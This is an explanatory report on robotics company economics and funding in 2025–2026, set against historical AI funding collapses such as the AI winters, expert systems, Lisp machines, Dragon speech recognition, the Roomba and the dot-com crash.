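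At the rent its maker assumes, such a robot has to work longer than a normal shift to match the cost of a person. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) reports that Agility rents Digit out, and that its investor documents assume about $8,500 a month per robot, against $30 an hour for a worker including benefits. A robot that works one eight-hour shift each weekday costs the customer about $50 an hour. To match the worker's cost, it has to work about 283 hours a month, or more than nine hours every day. If it works at half a person's speed, it has to run for almost 19 hours a day. Agility says that running a robot costs it $10 to $12 an hour and could fall to $2 or $3. But Agility published these numbers while preparing to list its shares, and Beer, who works for a venture capital firm, discounts them for that reason.

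### Narrow machines and general ones

Four listed companies in F-Prime's figures for the end of 2025 show the contrast. The margin is profit before interest, tax and depreciation, as a share of revenue.

| Company | Product | Annual revenue | Margin | Value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Surgical | Surgical robots | $9.6 billion | 35% | 20 |
| Symbotic | Warehouse automation | $2.2 billion | −2% | 14 |
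| Ecovacs | Household cleaning robots | $2.8 billion | 10% | 2.2 |
| UBTech | Humanoids | $210 million | −67% | 39 |

Intuitive could operate without money from investors. A surgeon controls every movement of its robots, so the product doesn't depend on better AI, and hospitals have to keep buying instruments for the machines they own. In 2009, during a deep recession, Intuitive sold about as many machines as in 2008, and its revenue grew by 20%.

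UBTech was losing about $140 million a year and would have to keep covering that loss. If investors valued UBTech at the same multiple of revenue as Ecovacs, it would lose 94% of its value. Large groups such as Tesla and Hyundai can fund humanoids from their other businesses, but a start-up like Humanoid cannot. The $152 million Humanoid raised in July would cover losses at UBTech's rate for about 13 months.

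A robotics company with a narrow product and real customers can still be vulnerable. Symbotic, for example, made a small loss, and most of its revenue comes from one customer, Walmart. Factories also cut robot orders quickly in a recession. Installations of industrial robots fell by almost half in 2009, though they recovered within a year.

Farm robots have done worst. F-Prime's list of robotics companies that shut down in 2025 includes several that made farm robots, one of them an autonomous tractor. Part of the difficulty is that much farm work is seasonal. A $120,000 machine that lasts six years must earn about $27,600 a year to return 10%. That is $92 a day if it works 300 days a year, but $690 a day if it weeds for only 40. Milking robots, which dairy farms have used since 1992, avoid the problem because cows need milking every day.

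Renting out robots adds another risk, because the company pays for them long before the rent covers their cost. Neoclouds have the same problem with chips. The International Federation of Robotics reports that renting is already the main business model for professional service robots in the United States. If a company builds a cleaning robot for $60,000 and rents it out for $2,000 a month, of which $500 goes on upkeep, it gets its money back after 40 months. Supplying 1,000 customers with one robot each would take $60 million upfront, and if lenders withdrew, the company couldn't deliver robots even to customers who were ready to pay.

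### Would talent and money move to robots?

The strongest argument that robotics would gain is that it lacks the engineers a crash would release. Those who know how to train large models could adapt them to robots, and they would cost less to hire once the labs stopped bidding for them. Customers would also have a reason to buy robots even if enthusiasm for AI faded, because they compare a robot's price with a worker's wage, and the federation expects labour shortages to keep raising demand. From 2021 to 2023, funding for robots built for a single industry held up while funding for other robots collapsed, which fits this view.

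But robotics companies need money to hire laid-off engineers, and many get it from the same sources as AI labs. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI all invested in Figure in 2024. Investors in humanoid robots are also betting that general robot models will improve as chatbots did, so a loss of faith in AI progress would directly reduce what they are willing to pay. Valuations could fall a long way because they have risen much faster than sales. In 2025 F-Prime put the combined value of private robotics companies worth at least $1 billion at $233 billion, up 87% from a year before, while revenue at the median listed company grew by 24%.

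The second argument is stronger for humanoids and the first for narrow machines. But the companies that make narrow machines are too small to absorb much of what a crash would release. F-Prime's single-industry companies together raised $11.9 billion in 2025, less than 2% of Goldman's estimate of AI capital expenditure for 2026.

### What investors did in autumn 2026

Funding for robotics in China began to shrink in September, before AI shares peaked. Unitree's shares had fallen 55% from their high by 21 September, and regulators informally held back listings by other humanoid robot makers. Companies would have to show recurring revenue, and either shrinking losses or real innovation, before listing, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026).

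潮涌AI reports 91 robotics deals worth about $4.4 billion in August, but only 19 worth about $0.7 billion in the first half of October. A public holiday explains part of the drop, but companies often announce deals months after agreeing to them, so the real slowdown may have been sharper. Firms that had refused to raise less than a billion yuan (about $140 million) began to accept a tenth of that. In one case, existing shareholders offered to sell at a valuation of 12 billion yuan while the company was seeking new investment at 22 billion.

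More than 20 robot companies closed, entered insolvency proceedings or shut down a business line between February 2025 and September 2026. One maker of four-legged inspection robots stopped work eight months after its founding, although it had announced nearly a billion yuan of orders. Half of these were framework agreements, which do not oblige the customer to buy, and the rest were only prospective orders from local governments.

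Western investors kept funding robotics for longer. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* cites Crunchbase's figure of $9.9 billion for robotics funding worldwide in the third quarter, about 6% of all venture funding and up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. That quarter ended before AI shares fell, and the deals announced in November are too few to show whether the fall has affected investment.

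An investment manager quoted in 钛媒体's *融资腰斩、IPO收窄* said that people doing real work felt relieved when the bubble burst. Their companies have not clearly gained yet. Mech-Mind, which sells cameras and software that help factory robots see what they are picking up, listed in Hong Kong on 1 September. Its shares fell below the offer price on the first day and later traded 23% under it. The largest Chinese robot companies were still raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a time from private investors, while smaller ones struggled to raise anything.

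## What happened to applied AI after earlier funding collapses

Earlier funding collapses are a partial test of the forecast that a crash would push money and engineers towards modest, useful products. Funding for AI research and companies fell most clearly in the late 1980s, and the slumps after such collapses are known as AI winters. Investors also abandoned young internet companies for several years after 2000. Useful products survived both periods, but most of the AI products grew out of work that had begun before funding collapsed.

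### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, to review the field. Lighthill supported factory automation and research on the brain, but opposed funding a general science of intelligent machines that would join them. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) quotes his doubts about AI as "an integrated field of research". The cuts fell hardest on Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, whose robot could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the review to justify withdrawing the laboratory's funding. Large-scale British funding returned only in 1983, when the government and industry committed £350 million to the Alvey programme for computing research.

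In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, required the department's research to have a direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. The three leading university laboratories lost little funding, but DARPA wanted quicker and more tangible results from them. DARPA also spent $3 million a year for five years on speech recognition. It cancelled a planned five-year follow-up after a dispute over whether the systems had met their goals.

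Haigh argues that AI did not go through a general winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American society for AI specialists grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, supposedly the worst years. The field was clearly still growing, though membership figures don't show whether researchers who lost grants found new ones.

At least one researcher moved to applied work because of the cuts. Peter Hart had worked on SRI's robot, and when its funding ran out he turned to programs that helped geologists look for minerals. In 1983, as the next AI bubble was growing, he co-founded a company to sell similar systems to businesses.

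### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Hart's new field was expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected by interviewing specialists. The best-known example, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). One rule might add a missing cable to any order that included a disk drive. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Hart recalled that new expert-system companies seemed to appear every week.

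Government money added to the boom. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and faster computers. According to the National Research Council, federal funding for AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

Expert systems were expensive to maintain because someone had to change the rules whenever products or practices changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the annual bill would have been about $6 million, which DEC could easily afford out of its savings. A company whose system saved $500,000 a year could have paid for only five such people. Haigh adds that a shortage of AI specialists had driven up their wages.

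The companies selling these systems made matters worse. Phillips (1999) interviewed people from the industry for *If It Works, It's Not AI* and found that many founders were academics with little business experience. Their companies often sold tools for building expert systems to customers who lacked the skills to use them and would have been better served by a finished product. The software also worked poorly with customers' existing computers. In 1987 and 1988 the four leading software companies all lost money and cut staff. One of them, Teknowledge, merged with a factory-automation company in 1989, and another, Inference, later concentrated on software for customer help desks.

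Makers of Lisp machines declined faster. These expensive computers were designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Revenue at the largest maker, Symbolics, fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $55.6 million two years later. Its rival Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. According to Withington (1991), Symbolics was the only company still trying to sell the machines and had shrunk to about a sixth of its peak size. Symbolics entered bankruptcy in 1993.

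Cuts in government funding do not seem to have started the collapse of the Lisp machine market, since federal AI funding was still rising in 1987. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, blamed cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun. In a post quoted in lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007), he wrote that new software let these workstations run Lisp nearly as well as his company's machines. Customers could therefore keep their Lisp programs and pay less for hardware. Investors who expect small models to take work away from data centres are predicting a similar change.

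Government cuts followed. DARPA abandoned its self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that the programme's budget fell from $132 million in 1988 to less than $100 million by 1990. A revised plan listed machine intelligence as just one kind of software, and a new programme for supercomputers and networks absorbed most of what remained.

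Pressure for quick results also damaged applied work. One Strategic Computing project, Pilot's Associate, was meant to help fighter pilots make decisions. It gave an impressive demonstration in March 1988, but DARPA then ordered the team to stop taking risks and build something ready for an existing aircraft. The engineers switched to more conservative technology, and no such system had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

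### The same work under other names

According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, an account of the AI winter in Communications of the ACM, investors stopped funding AI start-ups, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. He found no sign that established academics left the field in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, which hurt students and young researchers. Companies kept using if-then rules but called them business logic. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any more.

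Patents give a rough measure of how much applied work continued. The National Research Council counted about 100 new AI-related patents in the United States in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996. Changes to the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase. Most belonged to private companies, including electronics and car makers, which built the methods into larger products.

Cheque reading took about a decade to reach the market. In the mid-1980s researchers at Bell Labs, the telephone company AT&T's research arm, began training neural networks to read handwritten digits, using postcodes supplied by the US Postal Service. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by experts. AT&T funded the researchers itself through the AI winter. In 1996 the cash-machine maker NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines.

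HNC Software, a small company founded in San Diego in 1986, first sold specialised computers for neural networks and then moved into applications. In 1992 it launched Falcon, a fraud detection system that compares each card payment with the customer's usual spending and scores it, so that a bank can stop or question the most suspicious payments. HNC went public in 1995. David Waltz, then head of computer science research at the NEC Research Institute, credited such systems to three decades of federal support for basic AI research.

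DARPA funded a program called DART that helped the American military plan the movement of troops and supplies during the Gulf War of 1991. Agency officials, who had an obvious interest in defending their spending, later said it had repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI over 30 years. DART shows that some applied AI work kept its funding while the wider program shrank.

Users did not always welcome AI built into ordinary software. In 1993, Microsoft researchers began a project to estimate from users' actions whether they needed help. It led to the animated assistant in Office 97, which became notorious for interrupting people. Microsoft turned the assistant off by default in 2001.

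### Did the cuts create speech recognition?

Speech recognition looks like a clear case of AI moving into practical use after a funding collapse, but the dates do not support that. James and Janet Baker worked on DARPA's speech programme as doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. While others tried to teach computers grammar and background knowledge, the Bakers relied on statistics. Their program looked for the words W that gave the highest value of:

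P(sounds | W) × P(W)

A speech recognition program scores a possible transcription by multiplying the probability that someone saying those words would make the recorded sounds by the probability of the words in English. Suppose a person says "she bought ice cream", and the probability of the sounds is 0.5 for "I scream" and 0.4 for "ice cream". If "ice cream" follows "she bought" once in 100 times and "I scream" once in a million, "ice cream" scores 8,000 times higher.

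This method needed text and computing power rather than experts, and both became cheaper during the winter. In the 1970s, the Bakers' program took about an hour on an IBM mainframe to decode one sentence.

The Bakers left for IBM in 1975, before DARPA ended its speech programme. They moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon in 1979 because IBM seemed reluctant to sell simpler products, and Exxon gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. Losing Exxon's backing led them to found Dragon Systems in 1982, but that was during the boom of the early 1980s.

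Public money then helped Dragon through the second AI winter. DARPA had resumed large-scale speech research in 1984 and continued funding it because this part of Strategic Computing was making good progress. The National Research Council lists government contracts for Dragon in 1986, 1991 and 1993. In 1990 the company released a dictation program that required users to pause after every word. Few people in the general market bought it, but some disabled people adopted it because it let them control a computer entirely by voice.

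Dragon released its first program for ordinary continuous speech in 1997, 15 years after the company was founded. Dragon and IBM together sold more than 75,000 copies of their competing products by the end of that year. In 2000 Dragon's founders, the Bakers, sold the company to the Belgian firm Lernout & Hauspie for shares, which became worthless when an accounting fraud was exposed and the buyer went bankrupt. The software outlasted both companies because another company, which later took the name Nuance, bought it in 2001. Microsoft's assistant for writing up doctors' appointments comes from that business.

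### From insect-like robots to the Roomba

The robot vacuum cleaner also grew out of research done during the boom. SRI's robot had used cameras and other sensors to build a model of a room, then planned a route through it before moving. Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought this was the wrong approach because insects get around well with tiny brains. In 1986, the year AI conference attendance peaked, he published a design that controlled a robot through layers of simple behaviours. The lowest layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, and the next might make it wander. Each layer linked sensors directly to movement, so the robot could react without a complete map.

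Brooks founded iRobot with his former students Colin Angle and Helen Greiner in 1990, when funding for AI companies was scarce. The company spent its first twelve years on research contracts, toys and military robots, some of which DARPA paid for. In September 2002 it launched the Roomba for about $200. The early model spiralled outwards, followed walls and changed direction when it hit something. It repeated some areas and missed others, but eventually covered most of a floor. iRobot had sold more than a million by late 2004.

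The AI winter may have helped Brooks's ideas spread, though it did not start this research. Haigh argues that researchers' loss of faith in the older methods made room for new ones, and in 1997 Brooks became head of MIT's AI laboratory. Despite the Roomba's success, iRobot eventually lost much of its market to cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese, and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

### Start-ups after the dot-com crash

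Start-up funding fell by far more dollars after 2000 than AI funding did in either AI winter. These approximate figures for American venture capital come from the MoneyTree survey, which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers ran with the National Venture Capital Association.

| Year | Venture funding |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $21 billion |
| 1999 | $55 billion |
| 2000 | $105 billion |
| 2001 | $41 billion |
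| 2002 | $22 billion |
| 2003 | $20 billion |
| 2004 | $22 billion |
| 2005 | $23 billion |

Funding fell by about 81% between 2000 and 2003, back to roughly its 1998 level. The number of deals dropped from about 8,000 a year to about 3,000. Annual funding did not return to its 2000 peak until the late 2010s.

The research firm Webmergers counted 225 shutdowns of internet companies in 2000 and 537 in 2001. Yet Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller found that about 48% of the dot-com companies they studied were still operating in late 2004, a survival rate similar to or better than that of other young industries. Their sample came from companies that had sought money from one venture capital firm. Those that raised venture capital were no more likely to survive, and many of the survivors stayed small.

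A few small web companies did very well:

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Blogger, a blogging service | Ran out of money in early 2001 and lost all its staff except one founder, who kept it running until Google bought it in 2003 |
| TripAdvisor, a travel site | Started in 2000, found a way to earn money from travel advertising, and sold itself to the internet group IAC in 2004 |
| Netflix, then a DVD rental service | Laid off about a third of its staff in 2001 and sold shares to the public in 2002 |
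| Flickr, a photo-sharing site | Launched in 2004 by a company that had failed to raise money for an online game, and sold to Yahoo in 2005 |
| Skype, an internet calling service | Started in 2003 and sold to eBay for about $2.6 billion in 2005 |

These famous successes are weak evidence about a typical start-up, but they show that founders could build a web product with very little money, partly because free software had replaced much of what companies bought in the 1990s. Blogger and Flickr also needed buyers that were still profitable, and Google, Yahoo and eBay had come through the crash with growing businesses. A small AI company could hope for a similar sale only if the large technology companies still had cash and wanted to buy.

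### What has changed since the winters

More than a billion people use AI now, far more than before either winter. Customers had bought only about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. In *The end of the winters*, Fenollosa (2025) argues that the earlier slumps came after grand promises produced mostly useless models. He writes that today's models would stay useful even if they never improved, so the worst case is an "AI autumn" in which researchers make models smaller and more efficient.

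DEC's expert system XCON worked, and the company valued it, but the industry around expert systems still collapsed because most customers could not afford the upkeep. Many users of today's AI products pay nothing, and a service with a billion users can still fail if they bring in less than it costs to run. The number of users makes it very likely that people will want AI products after a crash, but it does not show which companies will survive to sell them.

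Government contracts on the scale that kept Dragon and iRobot going could still support a company making speech tools or simple robots, but they would not pay for training a leading model.

In the 1980s, customers of Lisp Machines Inc. were left with computers whose maker had gone bankrupt. Small companies today can also avoid that danger by downloading open-weight models, which keep working whatever happens to their makers.

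Computing may not get cheaper as reliably as it did in the 1990s. Dragon could wait for desktop computers to become fast enough because millions of people were buying them for other reasons, and those sales funded better chips regardless of AI investment. Data centres now provide 93% of Nvidia's revenue, most of it from AI, so a crash would cut the money available to develop the chips that run large models. Phone sales would still fund better phone chips, which would favour products small enough to run on phones.
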